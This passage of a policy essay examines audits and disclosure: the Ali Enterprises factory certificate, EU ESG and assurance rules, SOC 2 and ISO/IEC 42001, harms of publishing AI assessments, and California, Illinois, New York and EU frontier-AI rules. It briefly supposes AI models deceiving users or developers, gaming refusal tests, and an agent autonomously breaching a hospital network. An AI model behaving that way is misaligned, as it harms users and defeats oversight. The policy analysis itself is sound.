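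Short and colleagues did not compare private reports with published ones. Their closest evidence is that auditors recorded fewer violations at the same factory when its country's press was freer, perhaps because managers feared exposure by journalists. But other changes in the country could have had the same effect, and the researchers included press freedom only to isolate the influence of the auditors.

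### The certificate at Ali Enterprises

Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, made jeans for the German discount retailer KiK. On August 20, 2012, the Italian company RINA certified the factory under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that covers health and safety, child labour and wages. The standard's owner, the New York nonprofit Social Accountability International, confirmed the date in a statement reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Q & A*. On September 11, a fire at the factory killed more than 250 people.

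Survivors described locked emergency exits and barred windows, which Short and colleagues call clear violations of the standard. The factory owners' lawyer nevertheless cited the certificate in their defence, according to a New York Times article preserved by News Sniffer.

RINA (2018) maintained that the factory had met the standard during its two-stage audit, and that evidence collected after the fire suggested conditions had changed. This is more plausible for the locked doors than for the barred windows. Survivors' and workers' organisations filed a complaint against RINA in Italy under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*, the mediation failed when RINA refused to sign an agreement that would have led to payments to the families and required it to improve its audits.

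The case shows that a certificate only three weeks old can be badly wrong about the building it covers, but it does not establish why this one was wrong. The inspectors may have missed the dangers or seen them and said nothing, or the factory may have become more dangerous after they left. Pakistan Today's *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster* reports that Social Accountability International got much of its funding from corporations, so money could have played a part, but nobody has shown that it influenced the two inspectors who visited Ali Enterprises.

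Publishing the audit report could have helped by letting the workers, who used the doors every day, contradict the auditors. It would not have corrected any of these failures directly, because a report that wrongly passes the exits is still wrong after it is published.

Suppose 20 of 100 factories are dangerous. Auditors notice the danger in half of these and report nine-tenths of what they notice. They refuse a certificate to 9 factories and certify 91, of which 11, or 12 percent, are dangerous. If the auditors reported everything they noticed, the share would fall only to 11 percent. If they noticed every danger but still reported only nine-tenths, it would fall to 2 percent. If the auditors did not improve but published their reports, and workers corrected half of the wrong ones, it would fall to 6 percent.

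In this example, publishing the report does more good than perfect honesty would, but less than perfect inspection would. This result depends on workers being able to read the report and speak up without losing their jobs. Findings about unreleased AI models rarely have readers in that position.

Secrecy also matters after a disaster, when others want to learn what went wrong. In the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Fire kills 286*, the campaigner Deborah Lucchetti accused Social Accountability International of hiding behind a "veil of secrecy" and called on it to cooperate with groups working for the victims.

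### Europe separates ratings from advice

The European Union has regulated ESG ratings directly since July 2, 2026, and existing agencies had until November 2 to seek authorisation, according to the law firm Linklaters. It is too early to know whether ratings have improved.

Under the regulation, an ESG rating agency may not sell consulting to investors or companies, issue credit ratings, audit accounts or provide assurance on sustainability reports. It may offer investment or insurance services if it keeps them separate from its ratings, but this exception is not available for consulting, credit ratings or auditing.

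In *Consulting activities to investors or undertakings* (2026), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises the agencies, explains which advice the ban covers. Agencies must separate their rating work from advice on sustainability strategy or disclosures that helps a client raise its rating, but not from tax advice, which is too remote from the rating. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) adds that, at agencies with other lines of business, rating staff must work in physically separate areas and declare once a year that they take no part in the other activities.

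The ban applies to each legal entity rather than to the whole corporate group, so a consulting firm may own an ESG rating agency as long as the two are separate companies. Vigeo Eiris was also a separate company when its ratings began to favour Moody's clients, so legal separation would not have removed the incentive that Li and colleagues studied. But the regulation lets ESMA intervene when an agency's owner or a sister company creates a conflict of interest, and ESMA can order the agency to stop issuing ratings. Much will therefore depend on how willing ESMA is to use this power.

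Agencies must publish their methods and main assumptions and give subscribers and rated companies more detail, but they need not disclose trade secrets. They must also keep the records needed to reproduce each rating for at least five years, and ESMA can demand to see them. A regulator can therefore check the parts of the reasoning that the public has to take on trust. Before its first rating appears, a rated company gets at least two working days to point out factual errors, but the regulation gives it no right to approve the result.

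The regulation does not cover private ratings that nobody intends to publish or distribute. This makes sense because a company that commissions a rating for its own managers is buying advice. The regulation also exempts ratings developed solely for certification and not aimed at investors. A factory certificate like the one at Ali Enterprises would probably be exempt, although workers and shoppers may rely on it as heavily as investors rely on a rating.

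### Assurance after the cuts to EU reporting

Assurance is meant to give readers of a company's own sustainability report more than a grade. Under the EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, large companies must publish such a report and have an independent assessor check it. *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) sharply reduced the number of companies that must do this.

The old rules were due to apply to any company that exceeded two of three limits: 250 employees, €50 million in turnover and €25 million in assets. From the 2027 financial year, only companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover have to report, according to Accountancy Europe's *Omnibus explained* (2026).

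The companies that remain still need limited assurance, in which the assessor does less work than in a normal audit and usually concludes only that it has found no sign of a serious error. The EU had planned to consider moving to reasonable assurance, the level of a financial audit, in which the assessor states that the report is correct in all important respects. The new directive dropped that plan so as not to raise companies' costs, according to its preamble. It also postponed the deadline for a common European standard for limited assurance from October 2026 to July 2027.

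Under certain conditions, companies may leave out trade secrets, classified information and anything that would seriously harm their commercial position. Suppliers with up to 1,000 employees may refuse to give a reporting company more information than a simplified voluntary standard covers, and assessors must respect the refusal. A retailer's report can therefore receive clean assurance even if neither the retailer nor its assessor knows much about conditions at a supplier with 300 workers. This limit usefully reduces small suppliers' paperwork, but readers need to know that the assurance doesn't cover what those suppliers withhold.

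Two international standards tighten the rules. ISSA 5000, the accountants' new standard for sustainability assurance, sets requirements for planning the work, gathering evidence and reporting. A companion set of ethics standards, which the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants issued in January 2025, sets requirements for assessors' independence. Both apply to reporting periods that begin from mid-December 2026, so most of the first reports under them will appear in 2028.

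The ethics standards hold sustainability assessors, whether or not they are accountants, to much the same rules as financial auditors. For example, a firm that designs a listed company's system for measuring emissions generally may not then provide assurance on the figures it produces. The standards bind assessors only where a government, regulator or professional body adopts them. They also do not require a company to publish the advice it received, so a reader may see a clean conclusion without learning how many problems a consultant had found the year before.

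### Advice for companies that are not ready

Consultants can reasonably reply that many companies need advice before assurance is useful. If a factory keeps no record of working hours, an assessor can only conclude that the evidence is missing. A consultant can introduce timesheets, train the supervisors and correct the first mistakes in private, so that a year later an assessor has records to test. If the findings were going to be published from the start, the factory might have refused to let anyone in.

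The number of violations falls in successive factory audits, which is consistent with this account but does not confirm it. The EU's voluntary reporting standard for smaller companies similarly lets them practise on a shorter list of questions without compulsory assurance.

The argument justifies private advice, but not letting the adviser award the certificate. One firm can set up the timesheets and another can test them. That costs more, because the second firm has to learn how the factory works, and it may be difficult in a field with few experts. ESMA's distinction could limit the cost, since it separates only the advice that could influence the grade.

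The argument also holds only if the preparation period has an end date. A company that can prepare indefinitely can gain a reputation for working with a respected firm without ever facing a test that others can rely on. The EU made its introductory level of assurance permanent when it dropped its plan for reasonable assurance.

### The certificates AI companies show customers

AI companies use certificates too, mainly to reassure business customers. The most common is the SOC 2 report, though it is not strictly a certificate. An accountant examines the company's controls over the security of its systems and, if the company chooses, over availability, accuracy of processing, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year.

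A SOC 2 report is restricted-use, and customers usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement to read it, partly because the details could help an attacker. The company can also order a SOC 3 report, which is based on the same kind of examination but is short and general enough to publish.

Suppose the accountant checks 25 employee departures and finds that the company cancelled access late in 3 of them. If other controls made up for the delay, the accountant may still give a clean opinion. A customer who reads the Type 2 report sees the 3 late cases and the company's explanation, but a reader of the SOC 3 report sees only the clean opinion. If 500 people left the company each year, the same rate would mean about 60 late cancellations, which a hospital might find unacceptable.

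ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, deals with AI more directly. It requires a company to have a system for managing AI that includes assessing risks, assigning responsibility, auditing itself and correcting its mistakes. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under the standard.

| | What the auditor examines | What the public sees | Who can read the detailed results |
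|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Controls over data and systems | Usually only that a report exists | Customers under a confidentiality agreement |
| SOC 3 | The same controls | The auditor's opinion and a short description | No one, unless they also obtain the SOC 2 report |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's system for managing AI | The certificate and its scope | The company, the certifier and the certifier's accreditor |

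The rules on advice also differ. An accredited certifier may not sell consulting on the management systems it certifies, but an American accountant may help a client prepare for a SOC 2 examination and then conduct the examination itself, as long as the client's managers make the decisions and take responsibility for the controls.

A company seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate sets its own objectives and decides which risks to accept, so a cautious developer and a reckless one could both earn the certificate by following their own procedures. The certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter annual audits. At the pace Gomez and colleagues estimated, that period would span about ten major releases.

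All three can be good evidence that a company protects its customers' files, but none requires the auditor to test how a model behaves. A company could hold all three and still release a model that deceives its users or helps them carry out cyberattacks.

SOC reports offer a useful format for the full and shortened reports that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI. The same accountant can sign both the detailed report and the public one, so the company does not summarise its own results. But for AI, the public version would have to be compulsory. A company can order a SOC 2 report without a SOC 3 report, and one that expects a bad opinion has good reason to do so.

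## What publication can damage

Publishing an assessment can do harm, so a company that refuses to publish is not always hiding a failure. The details may help attackers or competitors, or give future models the answers to a test. Staff may speak less freely to an assessor who publishes, and readers may sue or panic. The best evidence on these harms comes from computer security and banking, where people have argued about publication for much longer than in AI.

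### Help for attackers

If an assessor shows that a model will help with cyberattacks, the full report may contain the exact requests that worked, which anyone could copy. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) studied the same danger for software flaws by comparing flaws that discoverers announced to everyone at once with flaws they first reported privately. The data, which Mitra and Ransbotham describe in LSE Business Review, came from 2.4 billion alerts recorded by intrusion detection systems at 960 firms.

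After immediate publication, attacks began sooner, spread faster and reached a larger share of the possible targets. But they also ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same. Mitra and Ransbotham infer that publication speeds up defence as well as attack, because attackers give up on a flaw once they can no longer exploit it. They therefore do not conclude that private reporting is better.

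The damage may still differ despite the equal totals, because early attacks meet fewer repaired systems and an alert does not show whether an attack succeeded. Publication also had a larger effect when people were reporting many flaws, perhaps because attackers prefer to strike when security staff are busy. This counts against immediate publication in 2026, when AI has been finding flaws faster than many maintainers can repair them.

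AI models differ from ordinary software in how long the details of a flaw stay dangerous. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can repair it for every user at once, after which the requests that exploited the flaw are nearly useless. But developers cannot repair copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Instructions for making a pathogen remain dangerous whatever happens to the model that produced them, so an assessor may never be able to publish them safely.

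### The leak at PHP

The PHP emergency shows what can happen when people learn of a software flaw before it is fixed. PHP is a programming language that, by some estimates, more than 70 percent of websites use. On October 21, 2026, its developers released patches for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take control of a web server without logging in.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer noticed signs of one of the flaws in 2024 while fixing a problem from an outside audit. Nobody then knew a practical way to exploit it, and every possible repair had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs. The security team decided by consensus and could not agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls this delay "a structural failure". On August 11, 2026, the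 security firm Calif reported a way to exploit the flaw, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem. The repair then became the foundation's top priority.

The developers planned to publish the patches on October 22, but the flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online two days earlier. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that Calif had also accidentally published a video of its attack. Calif deleted the video, but copies spread and, according to the foundation, helped people trying to build their own attacks. Early on October 21, Chainguard, a company that had received the patch in advance, released software containing it. Attackers could then study the patch while most users were still waiting for it. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's questions about the release.

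Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. A week later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls, hit targets in four countries and broken into a network linked to the American government. The feared wave of successful attacks had not happened by late October, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

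The case strongly supports keeping technical details private until a patch is ready, and perhaps for some time afterwards. The security company Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive the patch, partly because PHP's developers no longer update older versions.

The PHP2Shell case also shows how little protection secrecy may give. Two organisations reported the same problem on the same day, so neither could assume that attackers had not found it too. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to October 17, three days before the identification numbers circulated. Almost two years of private knowledge had not led to a repair. Announcing the suspicion in 2024 might have brought PHP more help, or it might have drawn attackers to a flaw that had no agreed fix.

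Some of the leaked material was more useful to attackers than the rest. On the evening of October 20, after the numbers and the video had spread, the foundation examined several supposed attacks that people were sharing and found that none worked. One evening is weak evidence, especially now that AI can do much of an attacker's work, but it suggests that briefly stating that a flaw exists is far less dangerous than publishing the patch or the method of attack.

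### Help for rivals

Brundage and colleagues accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential. An assessor who studies how a company trains its models learns which methods work, and a competitor could use a thorough report as a guide. Anthropic gave this reason for redacting parts of METR's report.

Publishing information that helps a competitor may or may not harm the public. Suppose a passage would save a rival three months of work. If it describes a better way to block requests for help with weapons, the rival's model becomes safer three months earlier, and only the company that invented the method loses. If it describes a better way to train models, customers get better products sooner, but the public has its own reason to want secrecy, because governments and safety researchers have less time to prepare and a developer with weak safeguards might catch up with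 a more careful one.

Companies would also do less research if competitors could copy every result. This is a good argument for protecting trade secrets, but it weakens as new models make older methods obsolete.

A company can usually avoid this damage without hiding the assessor's conclusion. For example, competitors could learn from METR's main estimate that Anthropic had found a way to go faster, but not how to do the same.

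### Tests that a model has already seen

Developers train models on text from the internet, so a model's training data may include a published test. Suppose a model can solve half of a set of 200 problems without having seen them before. If it has memorised the answers to 80 of the 200, it will get those 80 right along with half of the other 120, and score 70 percent instead of 50.

The effect of such an error depends on what the test measures. Memorised answers to a test of dangerous skills make a model look more dangerous than it is. But in a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, one that has learned to refuse the published requests will look safer than it is, because it may still obey when a user changes the wording.

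Bank regulators face a similar difficulty with stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a shock such as a deep recession. According to Chicago Booth's *Bank stress tests*, the economists Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra advised the Federal Reserve to keep its test models secret so that banks don't "study to the test". They also wanted it to publish each bank's exposures by asset type, country and maturity, so that investors could judge whether a bank had cheated.

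Brundage and colleagues want to protect the criteria of AI audits against gaming, but they also want procedures to be transparent and reproducible where possible. An assessor can partly meet both aims by publishing its method, the number of problems and a few samples, and keeping the other problems secret so it can use them to test the next model. Once it has replaced the old problems, it can publish them too. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether the problems were good, though a second assessor could check them in private. The assessor can publish scores immediately, because an earlier model's score does not help a new model pass.

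### Candour and the secrecy of bank examinations

Much of what an assessor learns comes from people who volunteer more than they have to. An engineer may admit that a monitoring system often fails, but not if the remark will appear in a public report with enough detail to identify them. If the assessor publishes such remarks, the company may also limit the assessor's access next time.

The same concern helps explain why American bank examinations are secret. Examiners rate a bank's condition, and the rules forbid the bank to release the results. Prescott (2008) argues that publication would make it harder for supervisors to collect information. He also defends the ban on voluntary disclosure. If banks could choose, those with good ratings would publish them, and people would infer that the rest had bad ratings. Allowing publication would therefore have effectively the same result as requiring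 it.

By this reasoning, if findings are kept secret to protect candour, the favourable ones must be kept secret too. An AI developer that quotes favourable findings in its system card but withholds unfavourable ones to protect candour is asking for a freedom that banks don't have.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (2024) replies that Prescott leaves out the benefits of publication, such as pressure from investors. Banks have reasons to mislead examiners even when the results are secret, so supervisors need penalties for doing so either way. The article proposes publishing the ratings and raising the penalties.

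Suppose bank examiners catch one lie in four. If a lie is worth 4 to the bank while ratings are secret, a fine of more than 16 will deter it. If publication makes a good rating more valuable and raises the gain from lying to 12, the fine must exceed 48. A government may be able to impose a fine that large on a bank. METR and Apollo cannot fine anyone, and most developers can refuse to admit them, so the argument that publication discourages candour is stronger for voluntary AI assessments than for bank examinations.

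Bank supervisors also miss problems. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability* (2024) argues that if outsiders had known more about Silicon Valley Bank's investments and uninsured deposits before it collapsed in March 2023, they might have raised alarms that its regulators did not. Depositors might also have withdrawn their money sooner, which would have helped those who withdrew but not necessarily the bank or its other customers.

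According to the ABA Banking Journal, Thomas Hoenig, then vice chairman of the agency that insures American bank deposits, proposed a compromise. Regulators would consider requiring large banks to disclose examiners' significant findings, such as weak control systems, and managers could add their own explanations. No one would have to publish what individual employees had told the examiners. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI similarly separates what employees tell Apollo's assessors from the assessors' findings.

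### Lawsuits and overreaction

A published finding can also help someone sue the developer. That is costly for the developer, but compensation for a person whom the model has harmed is not a loss to society. The public loses when fear of lawsuits stops companies from testing or from writing down what they find, as happened with some data breaches. Legislators can reduce that fear by protecting certain documents, as American states did for environmental self-audits, without making every conclusion secret.

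Overreaction is a more serious public concern in banking because it can cause the failure people fear. Depositors who withdraw early get all their money, while those who wait may not, so even a sound bank can fail if enough people expect it to. Knowledge at Wharton's *Avoiding the Slippery Slope toward a Bank Run* warns that publishing stress test results could start a run, though the tests may put too little pressure on banks if nothing is published.

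Delaying publication is one possible remedy. Bill Dudley, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, suggested publishing supervisors' actions after six months. Future of Capitalism's *Dudley Pushes Transparency in Bank Regulation* (2024) objects that the delay will not prevent a run if the bank still has the problem when the news appears. People who knew what was coming might also trade on it, and the same temptation would exist at any AI company with listed shares.

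An AI model has no equivalent of a bank run, in which fear itself can make a sound bank fail. If customers misread a report and abandon a safe model, the developer loses sales and the customers lose a useful tool, but the model is still safe. Taking a website offline during the PHP emergency was similarly expensive but reversible. Irei (2026) asked afterwards in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted to PHP2Shell and other flaws that AI had discovered. The small number of known victims does not prove that it had, because the shutdowns and hurried repairs may have prevented other attacks.

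Assessors can make misreading less likely by stating which model version they tested, how serious the problem is and whether the developer has fixed it. Brundage and colleagues also want every audit finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to expire automatically when those conditions change. Otherwise a hospital might reject a model because of a flaw that its developer fixed months ago.

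### Why regulators publish stress tests

Despite the danger of runs, American regulators have published the results of stress tests while keeping routine examinations secret. Richmond Fed (2009) attributes the difference to their purposes. The 2009 stress test was meant to give investors, creditors and trading partners confidence in the banks, and it could do so only if they saw what the government had learned. A routine examination can be effective without being published, because supervisors can act on the findings themselves. The stress test therefore resembles assurance, while the examination is closer to advice, except that supervisors can also give the bank orders.

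When the Federal Reserve planned to withhold individual banks' results from part of its 2020 stress tests, Schoenholtz and Cecchetti objected in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows* that "the main point of a supervisory stress test is disclosure." Goldstein and Sapra are more cautious in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* They list several costs of publication, including excessive reactions to public news and worse decisions by banks that want to look good, but conclude that it is beneficial overall because it promotes financial stability.

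A regulator may also do best by revealing only part of what it knows. *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) starts from the economist Jack Hirshleifer's 1971 result that information can destroy insurance. People can share a risk only while they don't know who will suffer the loss, so nobody would insure a house that everyone knew was going to burn down.

In a simplified version of their model, each of four banks owns a risky asset and gets into trouble if it ends up with less than 10. A regulator tests the assets and finds that their expected values are 7, 9, 11 and 13, but neither the banks nor the buyers know which is which. If the regulator says nothing, buyers pay the average, 10, for any of the assets, so all four banks can sell and be safe. If the regulator publishes each result, the banks with the assets worth 7 and 9 can no longer get the 10 they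 need.

In a crisis, the values at four banks might be 4, 7, 10 and 13, and a bank must sell for at least 10 to be safe. Buyers who don't know which bank has which value would pay the average, 8.5, so no bank would be safe. Full publication would make two banks safe. The regulator can make three safe by giving the same high score to the banks with 7, 10 and 13 and a low score to the bank with 4. The three high-scoring banks average 10, so buyers would pay enough for each of them to be safe.

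| What the regulator reveals | Safe banks in normal times | Safe banks in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 |
| Every result | 2 | 2 |
| A high or low score, with the crisis grouping | Not needed | 3 |

If the banks already know their own results, a bank with an asset worth 13 may refuse to sell it for 10, so the regulator generally has to reveal more and use more than two scores. With some further restrictions on how the regulator may assign scores, full publication is sometimes the best policy.

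This is the most rigorous argument for partial secrecy, but it does not apply easily to AI. In the banking model, secrecy makes a weak bank safe because buyers cannot distinguish it from a strong one. Secrecy does not fix a weak AI system, and it makes a hospital more likely to buy one by mistake. Secrecy could help in a narrower case, if insurers covered all developers at the same price but would refuse to cover those with known flaws. Even then, it would protect the developers' finances without repairing their systems.

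Goldstein and Leitner also assume that the regulator decides what to reveal with the aim of minimising losses across the banking system, whereas a developer with a redaction right decides according to its own interests. Even in the example, the regulator publicly gives the weakest bank a low score, so a developer that cites the model to justify withholding some of its results would have to accept that an outsider might publish the worst one.

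### Which parts of a report cause the harm

Some parts of an AI assessment report could do more harm than others if published. Suppose an assessor finds that a safeguard meant to stop a model from helping with cyberattacks does not work, and the developer has not yet fixed it. The table gives a rough judgement of how much harm each part of the report could do if the assessor published it immediately.

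| Part of the report | Misuse | Help to rivals | Spoiled tests | Lost candour | Lawsuits or overreaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion: the safeguard fails | Low | Low | None | Some | High |
| Severity: a novice could defeat it in an hour | Low | Low | None | Some | High |
| Method: two testers attacked it for three weeks | Low | Low | Low | None | Low |
| Evidence: logs, interviews and internal records | Some | Some | Some | High | High |
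| Test items: the 200 requests the testers used | Some | Low | High | None | Low |
| Exploit detail: the wording that defeats the safeguard | High | Low | Some | None | Low |
| Commercial data: how the developer built the safeguard | Some | High | None | Some | Low |

Publishing the conclusion could lead to lawsuits or overreaction, which is the strongest objection to doing so. Lawsuits are mainly the developer's problem, and publishing the severity as well makes overreaction less likely. If a hospital reads only "the safeguard fails", it may imagine something much worse than the actual flaw, which might be limited to cyberattack filters and not affect the hospital's use of the model.

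Assessors should sometimes delay a conclusion or word it carefully, though relatively few findings require this. If saying where the flaw is would let an attacker find it quickly, the assessor can publish a vaguer statement first, such as "one of the safeguards against cyberattacks does not meet the developer's own standard", and add the details after the repair. If only one employee could have revealed the problem, the assessor may need to find another source before publishing. If an unreleased model can do something competitors thought impossible, publishing that fact may prompt them to attempt it, even without details.

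The evidence is harder to handle because the same document often contains different kinds of information. One test log may contain a score that outsiders should see, a request that attackers could copy, an engineer's name and the amount of computing power the developer used. The assessor can publish the score and remove the other three, but this requires going through the log line by line. Withholding the whole log is much quicker, even when only a few lines are dangerous.

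## Rules that divide findings between boards, regulators and the public

A law can specify in advance who gets which parts of an assessment, so the assessor does not have to negotiate each passage with the developer. By December 2026, California, Illinois and New York had passed laws on frontier AI, and the European Union had a code of practice for companies covered by its AI Act. The rules differ most in what regulators receive. Illinois officials will receive the same redacted audit report as the public, while EU officials receive the developer's own report on each model with almost nothing removed.

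### What the American states have in common

California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, came first and has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each company must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could, in a single incident, materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion of damage by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

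When such a company releases a model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved, though it does not have to involve any. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required yearly audits starting in 2030, a delay meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The final law dropped the requirement. New York's legislators also removed an audit requirement from their RAISE Act, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports.

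The amended RAISE Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027 and closely follows California's law. It also allows the state's Department of Financial Services to consider further reporting and publication requirements, so New York could expand these requirements without passing another law.

The line about outside evaluators gives readers some help in interpreting what a transparency report leaves out. If a report mentions three outside assessors but describes the results of only two, readers can ask about the third. But the laws do not expressly require the developer to name its assessors or to mention one that started work and left. The developer is also required to include the line only when it makes a model available to others.

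All three states rely on confidential reports for models that a company uses internally. The developer sends a state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in Illinois and New York. The definition of an incident is narrow. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network on its own and caused $20 million of damage but injured nobody, none of the three states would require a report unless the agent had also deceived its developer in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. A flaw an assessor finds in a test would rarely qualify either.

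All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Grossman's argument that buyers can infer bad news from silence depends on a rule like this. A developer that learns that a safeguard against biological weapons has failed may be able to stay silent, but it cannot legally keep telling customers that the safeguard works.

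### The yearly audit in Illinois

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. From January 1, 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. A company that becomes a large developer after that date has 90 days to comply.

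The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the auditor to all the material it reasonably needs, including the full versions of documents that the developer published with redactions. Every auditor will therefore be able to compare the public and private versions, as METR did with Anthropic's risk reports in August. In return, the developer may impose confidentiality, limit note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises.

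The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the part of the Act that covers frameworks, transparency reports and audits. It must describe and explain any material deviation and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The report must list the people involved, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kinds of information they reviewed, which should let readers judge the auditor too.

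Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer may remove only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what must stay secret.

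These grounds do not include embarrassment, but the Act gives officials no clear way to check whether the developer has kept to them. The developer makes the redactions, and the agency and the attorney general can ask for access to the report only with those redactions in place. The Act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps during an investigation. Ordinarily, though, an Illinois official who doubted a redaction would be in much the same position as Liam Byrne's parliamentary committee, which had to ask Anthropic for METR's full report.

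The audit also measures a developer mainly against its own promises. Suppose one company's framework commits it to withdraw a model within 30 days if a novice can defeat its safeguards against biological weapons, and another's commits it only to "address weaknesses as appropriate". If both leave the same weakness in place for 60 days, the auditor will report a deviation at the first company and may find full compliance at the second. A developer can also face a penalty for breaking its own framework, so its lawyers have a good reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

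The developer chooses and pays the auditor. It may not make the payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer can hire a different auditor next year, which gives the current one a reason to please it. The researchers in Gujarat removed that incentive by assigning auditors and paying them from a central fund. The Act does not define "financial interest" or list services that an auditor may not sell, as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does for accountants, so it is unclear whether an auditor could also consult for the developer.

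Levi and colleagues, lawyers at a firm that advises companies, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one. This would be advisory, since the developer could keep the findings private and fix the problems before an auditor had to report on them. The first official audits could then look better than the companies' earlier conduct deserved, but problems could also be fixed a year sooner.

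The Act does not require anyone to give the audit report to the company's board, though directors can read the published version. It does require the company to give employees responsible for the risk of critical incidents an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers, and to tell its officers and directors about the complaints and its responses at least once a quarter. These employees can also go directly to the state agency or the attorney general, and the company may not punish them for it.

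### What the EU's AI Office receives

The safety part of the EU code applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Signing is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies that sign have an easier way to show that they comply with the AI Act, while companies that don't sign must prove it by other means.

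The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, by the time they put a model on the market. The report gives the results of every evaluation relevant to serious risks, explains why the company considers those risks acceptable and describes how it decided to proceed. The company may redact only what national security law requires. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days late.

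The company must also include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. If a model obeyed 10 of 200 dangerous requests in a test, five random examples would have a 23 percent chance of including at least one failure, while 60 would have a 97 percent chance. The office can ask for more examples, so it can check a summary that looks too good. Illinois officials will have no comparable right to examine the tests behind an audit.

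The code requires outside evaluation, with two exceptions (summarised in Future of Life Institute, 2025). A company can skip it if it can show that the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or if it cannot secure a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. It must justify either exception to the AI Office, so a company whose contract terms had driven every evaluator away would have to explain that to its regulator.

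An outside evaluator must be financially independent of the company and reach its conclusions free of the company's control. The Model Report must include the evaluator's own report if one is available, but only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. A contract could therefore keep the evaluator's wording from the AI Office. The company would still have to report the results, but the office would read them in the company's words, as readers of a system card do. The company must also describe the access it gave the evaluator, or have the evaluator describe it directly to the office, so that the office learns of any limits on that access.

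The public gets much less. A company must publish a summary of its Model Report only if, and to the extent that, this is needed to assess or reduce serious risks. It may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards if published.

Signatories must arrange assurance for their boards about the company's procedures as a whole, but the code sets no deadline for telling the board about a particular flaw.

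| | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment | Optional | Yearly audit from 2028 | Optional | Required, with two exceptions |
| Who chooses and pays the assessor | The developer, if it uses one | The developer | The developer, if it uses one | The developer chooses; the assessor may not depend on it financially |
| Who is entitled to the full report | No outsider | Only the auditor and the developer | No outsider | The AI Office, for the developer's Model Report |
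| What else regulators get | Confidential summaries of internal risks | The same, plus the redacted audit report | Confidential summaries of internal risks | The developer's framework, unredacted |
| What the public gets | Framework and transparency reports | The same, plus an audit summary and the redacted audit report | Framework and transparency reports | Summaries, where necessary |
| Grounds for redacting public documents | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | The same | Sensitive commercial information, effectiveness of safeguards |
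| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
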